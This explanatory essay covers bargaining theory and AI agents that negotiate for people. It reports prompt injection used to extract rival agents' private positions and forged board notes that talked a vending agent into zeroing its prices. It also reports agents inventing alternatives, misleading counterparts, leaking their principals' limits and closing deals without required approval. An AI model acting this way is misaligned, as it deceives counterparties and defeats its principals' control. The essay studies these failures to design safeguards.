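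Gauthier judges whether one person has made another worse off by asking what the other could have expected in that person's absence. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, stresses how much of the theory depends on this comparison. If the laptop's buyer did not exist, the owner would have a machine worth $500 to him and no scathing review. Her threat to post one is therefore excluded from the starting point, and the price returns from $725 to $750. Her refusal to buy remains part of the starting point, because it leaves him no worse off than if she did not exist.

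The same test applies to Bob throwing away his loaf, which Diffractor's ROSE value treats much like a threat. Alice would have had no bread without Bob, so by this test he does not make her worse off.

The difference is greatest when the fallback results from wrongdoing. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes Gauthier's example of someone who seizes the products of another person's labour and then says "let's make a deal". Suppose the seller stole the laptop from the buyer. If talks fail, he still has a laptop worth $500 to him and she has nothing, so Nash's formula gives the usual price of $750. If the thief had not been there, she would have a laptop worth $1,000 to her and he would have nothing. From that starting point there is no surplus to divide, and she should get her laptop back for free.

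Gauthier's rule for dividing gains is a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which splits money evenly on a straight frontier. In the laptop case, he and Nash therefore disagree only about the starting point.

The proviso also has awkward results. Gauthier allows someone upstream to dump waste in a river for his own convenience, even if it kills many of the fish downstream, because he gains nothing from the harm itself. In the musicians' case, if the starting point is what each would have with an empty flat next door, Luke gets 35 from playing alone every evening and Matthew gets 40. No schedule gives both of them that much, so they have nothing to bargain over.

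Lehning's main criticism is that the people in Gauthier's theory never agree on what they may bring to the bargain. They keep their talents and possessions as rights, however unequal these are. Lehning would have them agree first on the starting point and then on how to divide the gains. This matters to a buyer who needs a laptop for work tomorrow and cannot afford a new one. Gauthier's proviso lets the owner of a used laptop profit from her predicament as long as he did not cause it.

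### Can an agreement ignore power?

Gauthier also argued that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because people who were coerced into a deal have no reason of their own to keep it. The economist Ken Binmore, who helped design the 1989 outside-option experiment, worried that an agreement is also unlikely to last if it gives powerful people less than they could get by breaking it.

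*Social Contract II* (Binmore, 1988) treats the Nash solution as a prediction with no ethical merit, so whether anyone likes the result matters no more than whether they like 2 + 2 = 4. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) argues that fairness evolved to balance power, not to replace it. Hunter-gatherers, for example, share meat remarkably equally, but they hoard food when they think they can get away with it and share mostly because others would punish them if they didn't.

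Binmore thinks many different agreements can be stable, and that people choose among them with something like Rawls's test, asking what they would accept if they did not know which position they would occupy. His view therefore doesn't justify whatever the strong demand. He also ignores threats that nobody would want to carry out. If posting the review would only waste the buyer's time, Binmore would ignore her threat because it is not credible, and Gauthier would exclude it because it is unfair. If she is angry enough to enjoy writing the review, Binmore would count the threat, but Gauthier would still exclude it.

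Both arguments about stability apply better to continuing relationships than to a single sale. Once the buyer has paid and taken the laptop home, there is not much left of the agreement for either person to break. A marketplace that wants to protect its sellers can also remove the buyer's threat by reliably deleting retaliatory reviews. The actual fallback then becomes the one that Gauthier would choose.

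### Three prices for one laptop

Suppose the buyer has both a legitimate alternative and a threat. If the talks fail, a friend will give her an old computer, which would leave her $100 better off than she is now, and she will post a review that costs the owner $50 and costs her nothing. The talks end at a deadline, so both facts belong in the disagreement point. The rule is an even split in every case, and only the starting point changes:

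| Starting point | Without a deal (buyer, owner) | Even-split price | Buyer's share of the gains at $700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fallbacks | $100, $450 | $675 | 44% |
| No trade, threat removed | $100, $500 | $700 | 50% |
| Equal division of the original $500 surplus | $0, $500 | $750 | 60% |

A price of $700 is therefore slightly generous to the owner, exactly even, or generous to the buyer, depending on the starting point. The first row is the best forecast if the threat is credible. The second fits Gauthier's proviso, since the friend's offer harms nobody. Defending the third requires believing that having a generous friend should not entitle a person to a cheaper laptop.

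Even the third row is based on the assumption that the owner is entitled to the $500 the laptop is worth to him. Someone who also dropped that assumption and only wanted the two to end up with equal payoffs would set the price at $500. Each would then have $500, but the owner would gain nothing from the sale.

### What a fairness score measures

Researchers who score negotiating agents for fairness also have to decide whether to subtract what each party would get without a deal (its BATNA). In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied agents that divide items the two sides value differently. One way to score the results is Nash welfare, which multiplies the two parties' payoffs and so is high only if both do reasonably well. It can use either raw payoffs or gains above each party's BATNA. An agent that always walks away scores 68%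 of the maximum when raw payoffs are used and 0% when gains are used.

Both scores are correct. When an agent walks away, both sides still receive their BATNAs, which can be worth a lot, but neither gains anything from negotiating. The raw score includes this value, even though it existed before the agent sent a message.

The laptop example shows how misleading this can be. If the buyer has the $100 alternative and no threat, the raw product without a deal is 100 × 500 = 50,000, a fifth of the highest possible product of 250,000. A sale at $500 reaches that maximum, but the owner gains nothing at that price. If the product is calculated from each side's gain over its BATNA, the best price is $700.

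Using raw payoffs still means choosing a baseline of zero for everyone, and what zero means depends on how the researcher counts payoffs. If the researcher counts only what the owner gains over keeping the laptop, the price that maximizes the product of raw payoffs moves from $500 to $750, although nothing about the sale has changed. Raw payoffs are more useful for judging how well off people end up overall, provided that zero means something comparable for both.

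Scoring gains above the BATNA is better for judging negotiation, but it carries over any unfairness in the BATNA itself. If the review threat counts as part of the buyer's fallback, the coerced price of $675 gets a perfect score and $700 gets 99%. Smithline and colleagues also measure envy-freeness, meaning that neither side would rather have the other's share. That test does not use fallbacks, so it cannot detect an unfair one either.

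### A better fallback or a better agent

Correcting the disagreement point does not make the negotiators equally skilled. If the owner's agent has a bargaining weight of 0.8, the laptop sells for $900 even when neither side has made a threat and the buyer has no alternative. This inequality matters more as people start to negotiate through models of different quality.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested automated bargaining with real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each $100 to spend, and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Claude agents then listed the items and haggled over them on Slack without human intervention. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals together worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

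The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the mean price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus.

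Instructions to bargain aggressively mattered much less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

The participants' fairness ratings did not reflect the gap between the models. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

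That may well be true, but there are other possible explanations for the ratings. A difference of two or three dollars may fall within the range of prices that people consider fair for a used item. An average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. And the participants were colleagues who volunteered, so they may have been unusually forgiving.

Stronger models also get better prices in other experiments. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) finds that larger models do better as both buyers and sellers, although the choice of seller model matters more than the choice of buyer model. In Project Deal, the two effects were about equal. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) studies up to ten agents dividing items, bargaining over treaties and allocating a shared budget. Within the range of current frontier models, play shifts from fair to exploitative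 as capability rises. Unequal agents caused fewer problems in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. When competition was intense, greater capability did not always bring steady gains.

None of this shows how an unfair fallback affects a deal. Project Deal compared the same people, with the same belongings and minimum prices, under different agents. This makes it good evidence about the agents' skill, but it did not vary what people would have if a sale fell through. The scaling study varied the models' capability, their reasoning budgets, the number of agents and the degree of competition. Neither study tested whether people notice a bad fallback more readily than a bad agent, or whether they think a bad fallback makes a deal less fair.

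The two inequalities could also make each other worse, because a weak bargainer depends more on its fallback and so loses more when a threat makes that fallback worse. Researchers could test this in a version of Project Deal by guaranteeing some randomly chosen sellers a buyer for anything left unsold and checking whether the guarantee was worth more to sellers represented by Haiku.

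## How should a deployer set the walk-away point?

A deployer should calculate the walk-away price from what the principal would really do if the talks failed, then store it where the other side cannot argue with it. The steps are:

1. List the principal's real alternatives, including doing nothing.
2. Value each one, allowing for its costs and the chance that it falls through.
3. Convert the best one into a reservation value.
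4. Decide which events may change that number during the talks.
5. Decide who may override it.

### Pricing an alternative

Suppose the laptop's buyer can look for an equally good machine elsewhere. Looking costs her $20 in time and fares. She has a 60% chance of finding one for $800 and a 40% chance of having to pay $950. Such a machine is worth $1,000 to her, so on average the search gains her

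0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 − 20 = $120.

Going without a laptop gains her nothing, so searching, which gains her $120, is her BATNA. Buying from this owner at $880 would gain her the same amount, so $880 is her walk-away price.

She could easily set the limit too low or too high. If she counts on finding the cheap machine, she will set it at $820, the $800 price plus the $20 search. The agent would then turn down an offer of $850, and she would have to search, which would cost her $30 more on average. If she looks only at the most she might have to pay elsewhere, she will set it at $950. The agent would then accept an offer of $940, which is $60 more than searching would cost on average.

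We can estimate what such mistakes cost over many purchases by assuming that the owner's agent makes one final offer, equally likely to be any price from $700 to $1,000.

| Limit given to the buyer's agent | Mistake | Average loss per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| $820 | Refuses offers between $820 and $880 | $6 |
| $880 | None | $0 |
| $950 | Accepts offers between $880 and $950 | $8 |
| $1,000 | Accepts offers between $880 and $1,000 | $24 |

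The last row shows what happens if the deployer enters the laptop's value to the buyer and forgets that she has an alternative. The average loss grows with the square of the error, so a roughly correct limit is usually good enough. But small losses add up. Liang and Xu point out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could not afford to deal with one by one, which multiplies systematic errors as well as gains. Over 10,000 such negotiations, the $950 limit would cost a firm about $82,000.

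When the agents haggle, the limit can also change the price. If the talks end at a final deadline and the agents split the apparent surplus evenly, the buyer pays $725 with a limit of $950, $690 with a limit of $880 and $660 with a limit of $820. The overly strict $820 limit works like one of Schelling's commitments and saves her $30, but she loses every seller who needs between $820 and $880. A deployer might reasonably choose that gamble deliberately, but shouldn't end up taking it because of an arithmetic mistake.

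The walk-away price also depends on what the buyer can do if her alternative turns out badly. If she can keep searching at $20 a search, with the same odds each time, she should pass over a $950 machine and search again. She would need 1.67 searches on average to find an $800 machine, at a cost of $33, so her walk-away price would fall to $833. An interviewer who asks what she would do if the talks failed should therefore also ask what she would do if that alternative didn't work out.

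A buyer who dislikes risk should be willing to pay somewhat more than $880 for a guaranteed purchase, but never more than $970, the highest total cost of a single search. A firm that buys thousands of laptops can mostly ignore this adjustment, because good and bad searches average out.

### Getting the numbers from the principal

The example supplies odds and dollar values that a real buyer may never have thought about. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which studies choices under risk, treats people's difficulty in fully describing their preferences as the main source of mismatch between them and their agents. It finds that evidence from people's choices can reduce the mismatch. A deployer could ask the laptop buyer for her maximum price and also which listings she has already rejected, and at what prices.

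Someone who has never shopped for a used laptop may not have a maximum price. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct their preferences instead of only eliciting them. Showing the buyer a few current listings before asking for her limit would help her decide on one. It might also anchor her on the first price she sees, so the listings should be ones she could buy.

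A short interview can miss what a person already owns. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where interviews lasted less than ten minutes, one participant's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard he already had. A lower spending limit would not have fixed the mistake. He would still have had a snowboard without a deal, so a second one was probably worth little to him beyond its resale value.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured this kind of gap directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes. Each person's Claude agent then pitched, haggled and swapped with other people's agents on a trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare each person's ranking with the agent's.

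After a five-minute chat, the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be surprisingly good for such a short conversation, as Anthropic says, but of the 45 pairs that ten books make, a typical agent got only about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance.

In a book swap, the walk-away point is the book a person would take home if they made no further trade. Their agent should refuse any book they would like less. If agents judged these comparisons no better than other comparisons between books, they would get about two in five wrong. The mistakes would matter less for someone who still had the book they brought, because they already wanted to get rid of it and almost any swap might be an improvement. They would matter more after a good first trade, when the person had a book worth keeping.

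Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals. Skilful trading moves a person towards the top of the agent's list, which helps only if the list is right. When the researchers re-ran the trading floors dozens of times, the choice of model affected outcomes more than the agents' instructions did. A deployer with ten spare minutes would probably do better to extend the interview than to refine the bargaining instructions.

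### A target as well as a limit

An agent that knows only its limit may open with it. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent began its search for a bicycle by announcing it had "up to $100" to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75 and they settled on $65, so the announcement did no obvious harm, but a greedier seller could have asked for $100.

The remedy is to give the agent a separate target, the price it hopes to get. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) does this in a system for freight brokers, who hire carriers to move other companies' goods. A formula like the one Faratin and colleagues used sets every offer, and a language model only puts the offers into words. The broker's offers rise from a minimum rate towards a target rate, and the maximum rate is a ceiling at which the broker walks away.

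If the owner's agent in the laptop case concedes steadily from $900 to $500, and the buyer's agent concedes steadily from $600 towards its $880 limit, their offers cross at $724. If the buyer's agent concedes towards a target of $750 instead, they cross at $682.

However, the target can become a second limit. Under the freight formula, the broker accepts a rate only if it is at least as good as the broker's own next offer, and those offers stop at the target. Unless the target changes during the talks, the broker never pays more than the target, and the ceiling has no effect. A buyer's agent built this way would fail to reach a deal with an owner who needs at least $800, even though both sides would benefit from a sale at $840. Letting the agent accept anything up to $880 in the last round would fix this, as long as the owner doesn't know which round is last and hold out for it.

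Nguyen and colleagues tested the system in 115,125 simulated negotiations over invented loads. Its savings and agreement rates were similar to those of a 20-billion-parameter language model that chose its own prices. Using a formula to set prices therefore seems to reduce performance little in simple price talks, and it lets a manager trace how every offer was calculated. The comparison model was small, so a frontier model might well have done better than the formula.

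### When the limit may change

The buyer's walk-away price is the value of this laptop to her minus the gain from her best alternative, and either can change during the talks. If the owner admits that the battery is failing, which makes the laptop worth $60 less to the buyer, her limit falls from $880 to $820. If she has already searched and found the $800 machine, her limit is $800, because she has spent the $20 either way. If she found only the $950 machine and will not search again, her limit rises to $950.

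An emotional appeal from the owner's agent changes neither input. One workable rule is to let the buyer's agent lower its limit based on what the other side admits, but to require outside evidence before raising it. This is because sellers rarely invent faults in their own goods but have an incentive to invent rival buyers. Even a real rival would not change what the laptop is worth to the person the agent is buying for.

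Changing a limit after making an offer is more awkward. In the freight system, market prices can move the target during a negotiation. Fuel prices can cause this, as in 2026, when diesel futures rose 14% in a day after commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. If the new target is below the broker's last offer, the system repeats that offer. Otherwise, it finds the point on the new concession curve that matches the last offer and continues from there. Carriers would see taking back an offer as bad faith, and these rules prevent it.

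That is sensible for a target but risky for a limit. If the buyer finds a machine for less than her agent has already offered, the agent should withdraw the offer where the marketplace's rules allow it, even if this does some harm to its reputation.

### Who may override it

An agent's limit is unreliable if people can mislead the agent about who is in charge. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Nearly 70 journalists had access to its Slack channel, and they twice talked it into cutting every price to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it forged board meeting notes saying that the board had suspended the authority of its supervisor, another AI. Claudius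 also gave away a PlayStation 5 and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

The forged notes worked because they reached the agent through the same channel as its customers' messages, and the agent had to judge whether they were real. A principal should be able to change the limit through a separate login, and nobody should be able to change it by talking to the agent.

The main weakness of keeping the limit only in the prompt is that some opponents attack the instructions themselves, although recent models almost never accept a price beyond a stated limit in ordinary talks. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a competition run by Jared Curhan, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One high performer, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection (commands disguised as ordinary messages) to trick other agents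 into revealing their private positions. One reason to give the model the target and keep the limit in code is that an agent cannot reveal a number it has never seen.

Before the agent can accept a deal, a check in code compares the price with the limit. If the model has been flattered, confused or hacked into agreeing to a price over the limit, such as $881, the check still blocks the purchase. It can't detect that the limit is wrong or that the buyer already owns the same laptop.

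Human approval can catch those mistakes. Project Deal ran without it, but Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. Approval takes time, though, and a person who has approved 50 sensible deals may not read the next one carefully.

The methods can work together. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests agents whose principals set an acceptance threshold and a reservation value. The agent can accept any offer that meets the threshold, must ask about offers between the two, and must refuse anything worse than the reservation value. The laptop's buyer might let her agent pay up to $800 without asking, require approval from $800 to $880, and have a program block anything higher. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives a more general reason for this arrangement: a principal can benefit from letting an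 agent make some decisions even if she would not trust it with all of them.

Liu's benchmark has 1,764 scenarios, including refunds, medical bills and private sales. In 30% of them, the principal tightens the limit at the third turn, and in 10% the agent should walk away. Across 17 open-weight models, 48% of agreements broke at least one duty to the principal, such as respecting the limit, asking when required or keeping private facts private. In 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model, the agent made a deal or shared a protected document without the approval it needed.

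These were mostly small models with their reasoning switched off or turned down, so the figures probably understate how well frontier agents would do. A simple rule-based agent succeeded in 92% of the test scenarios, which suggests the task is not especially hard.

Liu tested extra safeguards on one model, and neither better prompting nor a guard in code substantially improved its overall success rate. This is weak evidence against checks in code, because success in the benchmark also required the agent to find an acceptable deal and keep its principal's secrets. A program that blocks bad purchases does not help the agent find a deal and may not help it keep secrets.

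The simulated principal in the benchmark also answers every question immediately. A real buyer may be asleep when an $860 offer expires. If the deployer trusts the $880 figure, the agent should accept, because paying $860 is better than searching. But if the deployer fully trusted that figure, the agent would have little need to ask her. One compromise is for the agent to treat silence as approval for small sums and as refusal for large ones.

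A deployer can also state the limit as a minimum gain instead of a maximum price. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows that this can block good trades when both sides' agents follow the same rule but estimate values differently. Suppose each laptop agent must secure at least half the surplus. The buyer's agent thinks the owner would take $400, so it will pay at most $700. The owner's agent thinks the buyer would pay $1,100, so it will accept no less than $800. No price satisfies both limits, so the laptop stays unsold even though both agents follow a fair rule. A walk-away price based on the principal's own alternatives avoids this problem because the agent doesn't need to guess how much the other side gains.

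### Defaults that someone else has chosen

Platform rules and contracts often determine what happens when talks fail, so a deployer who overlooks them can set the wrong walk-away point. In the outside-option models, the parties' alternatives affect the deal more when talks end at a final deadline than when a party chooses to leave. The laptop's buyer, whose search is worth $120, should therefore favour marketplaces with strict time-outs, and the owner should avoid them.

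Automatic renewal favours whoever prefers the old terms. Suppose the buyer has been renting a laptop for $60 a month on a yearly contract that renews automatically, and similar machines now rent for $40. If talks about a lower rent fail, she pays $720 for another year, so the rental company has no reason to accept less. If the contract lapsed instead, she could rent elsewhere for $480, plus the trouble of switching, which she values at $50, and the company might clear $300 by finding another customer. An even split would then put the year's rent at $415. Her agent should give notice before bargaining, if the contract allows that. If market rents had risen, the same clause would have protected her.

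A posted price helps the seller if he can guess the buyer's alternative. If the owner lists the laptop at $879 and promises to honour that price if the talks fail, paying it is a dollar better for the buyer than searching, so it becomes her BATNA. An owner's agent that expects her to pay $879 has no reason to accept $700. At a posted price of $900, she would search instead, and the listing would not affect her BATNA.

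The choice of default creates a conflict of interest when the deployer is not the principal. Suppose a marketplace runs the owner's agent and takes 10% of the sale price. The owner's walk-away price should rise from $500 to $556, since he keeps only 90% of what the buyer pays. If the marketplace leaves it at $500, a sale at that price earns the marketplace $50 and leaves the owner $50 worse off than no sale.

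Even with the right limit, the two want different things from the talks. Say the agent has an offer of $700 and could hold out for $750, with a 10% risk of losing the buyer:

| | Accept $700 | Hold out for $750 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, after commission | $630 | $657.50 on average |
| Marketplace | $70 | $67.50 on average |

A marketplace selling a laptop for its owner has a different disagreement point from the owner's. If the sale fails, the owner keeps a $500 laptop and the marketplace gets nothing, so the marketplace would rather accept an offer when the owner should hold out.

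A human agent who settled early to earn a commission could be breaching a duty of loyalty. Liu takes that duty from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. Anthropic wrote in its account of Project Deal that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf did not yet exist. According to PYMNTS, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to make binding deals with suppliers, while the rules governing these agents have not kept up.

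A firm that runs an agent for its own purchases at least bears the cost of a bad limit. If a marketplace that serves other people charged a fixed fee per listing, it would have no incentive to settle at $700, but it would also have less reason to care whether the laptop sells at all.

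## Should an agent disclose its fallback?

An agent should usually disclose a strong alternative that it can prove, but keep its exact walk-away price secret. Unproven claims have little effect, and a false claim about a rival offer can be fraud. But secrecy also makes some worthwhile deals fail.

### Silence as a signal

Suppose the laptop's owner thinks the buyer's fallback is equally likely to be worth $0 or $300. The talks end at a final deadline, so the fallback belongs in the disagreement point, and the agents split the surplus evenly. If the buyer's agent says nothing about her fallback, the owner's agent uses the average, $150. The price is then $675, and the buyer gets $325.

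A buyer whose fallback is worth $300 can do better by proving it. The surplus falls to $200, the price drops to $600 and she gets $400. But once owners expect strong buyers to do this, they can infer that a silent buyer is weak. A weak buyer who stays silent then pays $750 and gets $250.

The same thing happens with more than two possibilities, in a process economists call unravelling. If the fallback could be worth $0, $100, $200 or $300, the buyer with the $300 fallback discloses it first. That lowers the average fallback among the silent buyers to $100, so the $200 buyer discloses next, and then the $100 buyer.

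This depends on the owner being able to check the claim. Otherwise, weak buyers would also claim $300, and the price would return to $675. The owner must also believe that a strong buyer would have had proof to show. If strong buyers have proof only a third of the time, 40% of silent buyers are strong, and a silent buyer pays $690.

A strong buyer will also stay silent if proving her alternative would harm her more than it helps. Facing a price of $750, she would take her $300 alternative instead, so proving it gains her at most $100. The harm could exceed that if, for example, showing the proof breaks a promise to another seller.

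In the two-value example, buyers average $325 with or without disclosure. Disclosure gives strong buyers $75 more and weak buyers $75 less. A marketplace that banned proof of alternatives would therefore protect weak buyers at the expense of strong ones, without changing how owners fare on average.

A buyer might also prove that she has an alternative without revealing how good it is. De Magistris points out in *Investing in Outside Options in Bargaining* that a seller who knows the size of a rival offer need only undercut it slightly, but one who knows only that it exists may offer a bigger discount than necessary. Suppose the owner's agent makes one final offer and thinks the buyer's alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from $200 to $400. The agent's best price is $650. A buyer with a $300 alternative then pays about $50 less than if the agent had known the figure. But a buyer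 with a $380 alternative refuses, and a sale that would have produced a surplus of $120 fails.

### What secrecy costs

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this kind of loss in 1983. In their game, the buyer writes down a bid and the seller an ask, without seeing each other's number. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale.

Let the buyer's value v and the owner's value c each be equally likely to lie anywhere from $500 to $1,000, and let each person know only their own. In the best-known equilibrium, they choose

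bid = (2/3)v + 208.33 and ask = (2/3)c + 291.67.

The buyer who values the laptop at $1,000 bids $875, the owner who values it at $500 asks $625, and they trade at $750. The buyer stops at $875 because bidding one more dollar would not improve her average result. The extra dollar would let her buy the laptop an additional 0.3% of the time, gaining $125 each time, for an average gain of 37.5 cents. But it would also raise the price by 50 cents in the 75% of cases in which she would have bought the laptop anyway, for an average loss of 37.5 cents.

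This shading of bids and asks doesn't prevent a deal when the surplus is large. But if the buyer values the laptop at $800 and the owner at $700, she bids $742, he asks $758, and they lose a $100 surplus. Under these formulas, people trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least $125. They complete 56% of the worthwhile trades but collect 84% of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are the least valuable ones.

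*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* notes that buyers and sellers could jointly do better by naming their honest values, but honesty is hard to sustain. If owners always ask exactly what the laptop is worth to them, the buyer who values it at $1,000 does best to bid $833. She would then pay $667 instead of $750 to the owner who values it at $500.

Better rules cannot fully solve the problem. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, if it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure, even one with a mediator, can secure every worthwhile trade without outside money. In the example above, any such procedure can achieve at most 84% of the gains.

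The uncertainty is essential. If everyone knows that the buyer values the laptop at $800 or more and the owner at $700 or less, the marketplace can set the price at $750, and every sale goes through without anyone having to disclose anything.

Secrecy may prevent fewer deals between language models than the theory predicts. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time even though only the buyer knew how strong demand was. *Talking terms*, a study of supply-chain bargaining by Kirshner, Pan and Wu, also finds that language-model agents are more inclined to agree than people, so they waste less of the surplus but may divide it less equally.

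### When an alternative turns up during the talks

Whether a buyer benefits from openness can depend on when she has to decide. In *Transparency of outside options in bargaining*, Hwang and Li (2017) study a seller who repeatedly offers prices to a buyer without knowing how much she values the good. The buyer may get an outside option at a random time.

If the seller can see the option arrive, the buyer takes it immediately. The least eager buyer who might still be there gains nothing by staying, because the seller has no reason to offer her more than her option is worth. Once she has gone, the same reasoning applies to the next least eager buyer.

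This helps the buyer before the option arrives, even though it sounds bad for her. The seller cannot use a later option as an excuse for keeping his price high, and he cuts it quickly because eager buyers would otherwise wait for a lower one. If the arrival is private, there can be other equilibria in which he cuts the price more slowly.

The buyer would like to promise in advance to reveal any alternative she gets, but once she has one, she would rather hide it. The seller prefers the buyer's alternatives to be private. A person may find such a promise hard to keep, but a deployer could program the buyer's agent to announce every new alternative. The promise would help only if the seller could verify the program and knew that the buyer couldn't switch it off.

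### What agents do with the other side's limit

In one set of experiments, revealing an agent's limit helped that agent, although it would be expected to help the other side. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message without seeing the other's new offer. Each agent knew its own limit and, depending on the condition, either the other side's limit or only the range it came from.

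The table compares talks in which both limits were private with talks in which the researchers revealed one side's limit to its opponent. The same model played both roles.

| Model | Buyer's share of the surplus, both limits private | Buyer's share, seller knows her limit | Seller's share, both limits private | Seller's share, buyer knows his limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% | 47% | 68% |
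| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% | 60% | 64% |

With a $500 surplus, the Sonnet buyer would gain about $87 from having its limit revealed. The side that still had no information about its opponent's limit often opened with an offer beyond it, which worked like a tough commitment. The informed side opened more softly and conceded more, perhaps because it had evidence that a deal was possible and was trying to secure one.

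I would be reckless to tell an agent to announce its limit on this evidence, a deployer might conclude, and rightly.

A sale was always worthwhile in these talks. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not show the effect. Other opponents exploit a known limit, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Liu's benchmark of agents acting for a principal tests the harshest case, in which a scripted opponent that learns an agent's limit offers exactly that amount and never improves on it. A careful rule-based agent averaged 70% of the available surplus, but adding one sentence that stated its limit cut this to zero. When Liu added such a sentence to the messages of two small language models, their shares of the surplus fell by 30 and 32 percentage points in talks that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence.

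Many agents make the mistake of revealing their principal's limit unprompted. The 17 models revealed it in 2% to 80% of episodes, and all but one revealed it more often than they accepted a deal beyond it. One agent demanded $165 but added that its client would complain unless she got at least $145, and she got $145.

Revealing both sides' limits has mixed effects. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared full disclosure with telling agents only whether a profitable price existed. In talks of up to six messages, full disclosure improved a combined measure of agreement and equal division for seven of ten models. For Grok 4.7, it raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they went first and 17.4% when the buyer did. In the laptop case, those shares would mean prices of about $994 and $587.

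Full disclosure can also prevent profitable deals. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, each agent submitted a single price. Knowing everyone's exact values and costs led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less, so many profitable trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. For Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the drop was less than two percentage points.

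A marketplace could therefore collect both limits and tell the agents only whether a deal is possible. The agents would avoid hopeless talks without learning exactly how far they could push each other. But agents might misreport their limits, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies.

### Invented offers and stolen limits

People also lie about their alternatives. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (2000), anonymous pairs exchanged messages and offers over four games, without some of the information about each other's resources and alternatives. Proposers and responders chose deceptive strategies about equally often. The researchers later revealed the hidden information, so people could retaliate in the next game. The laptop's buyer and owner may never meet again, so neither has much reason to fear retaliation.

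In the house-sale experiment by Shah and colleagues, o4-mini invented a BATNA 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%. This was more common when the prompts left out details of the house and neighbourhood. Another language model assigned the labels behind these figures, and the gaps are small, so the figures are weak evidence that models lie more than people do.

Misleading statements seem far more common than outright lies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the informed agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. A second judge model drew the line between misleading claims and lies differently, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

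Training for profit can make this worse. The same researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based only on its own gains. When it played one role against an untrained opponent, it got better prices, but its honesty scores fell. When they trained it to play both roles against itself, it made fewer deals and reduced the total gains. A deployer who rewards an agent only for price will therefore probably need a separate check on what it claims.

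A principal can also deceive the other side through an honest agent. Kirshner and colleagues found that making agents believe they had higher costs could improve the supplier's results while hurting retailers and reducing overall efficiency. If the laptop's owner tells his agent that the repair shop has bid $700 when it has bid $450, the agent will repeat the lie in good faith, even if it has been trained to be honest.

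An opponent may try to extract an agent's fallback instead of waiting for the agent to disclose it. The largest test of such tactics is the competition that Curhan, Vaccaro and colleagues ran at MIT in early 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes how 253 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent then negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

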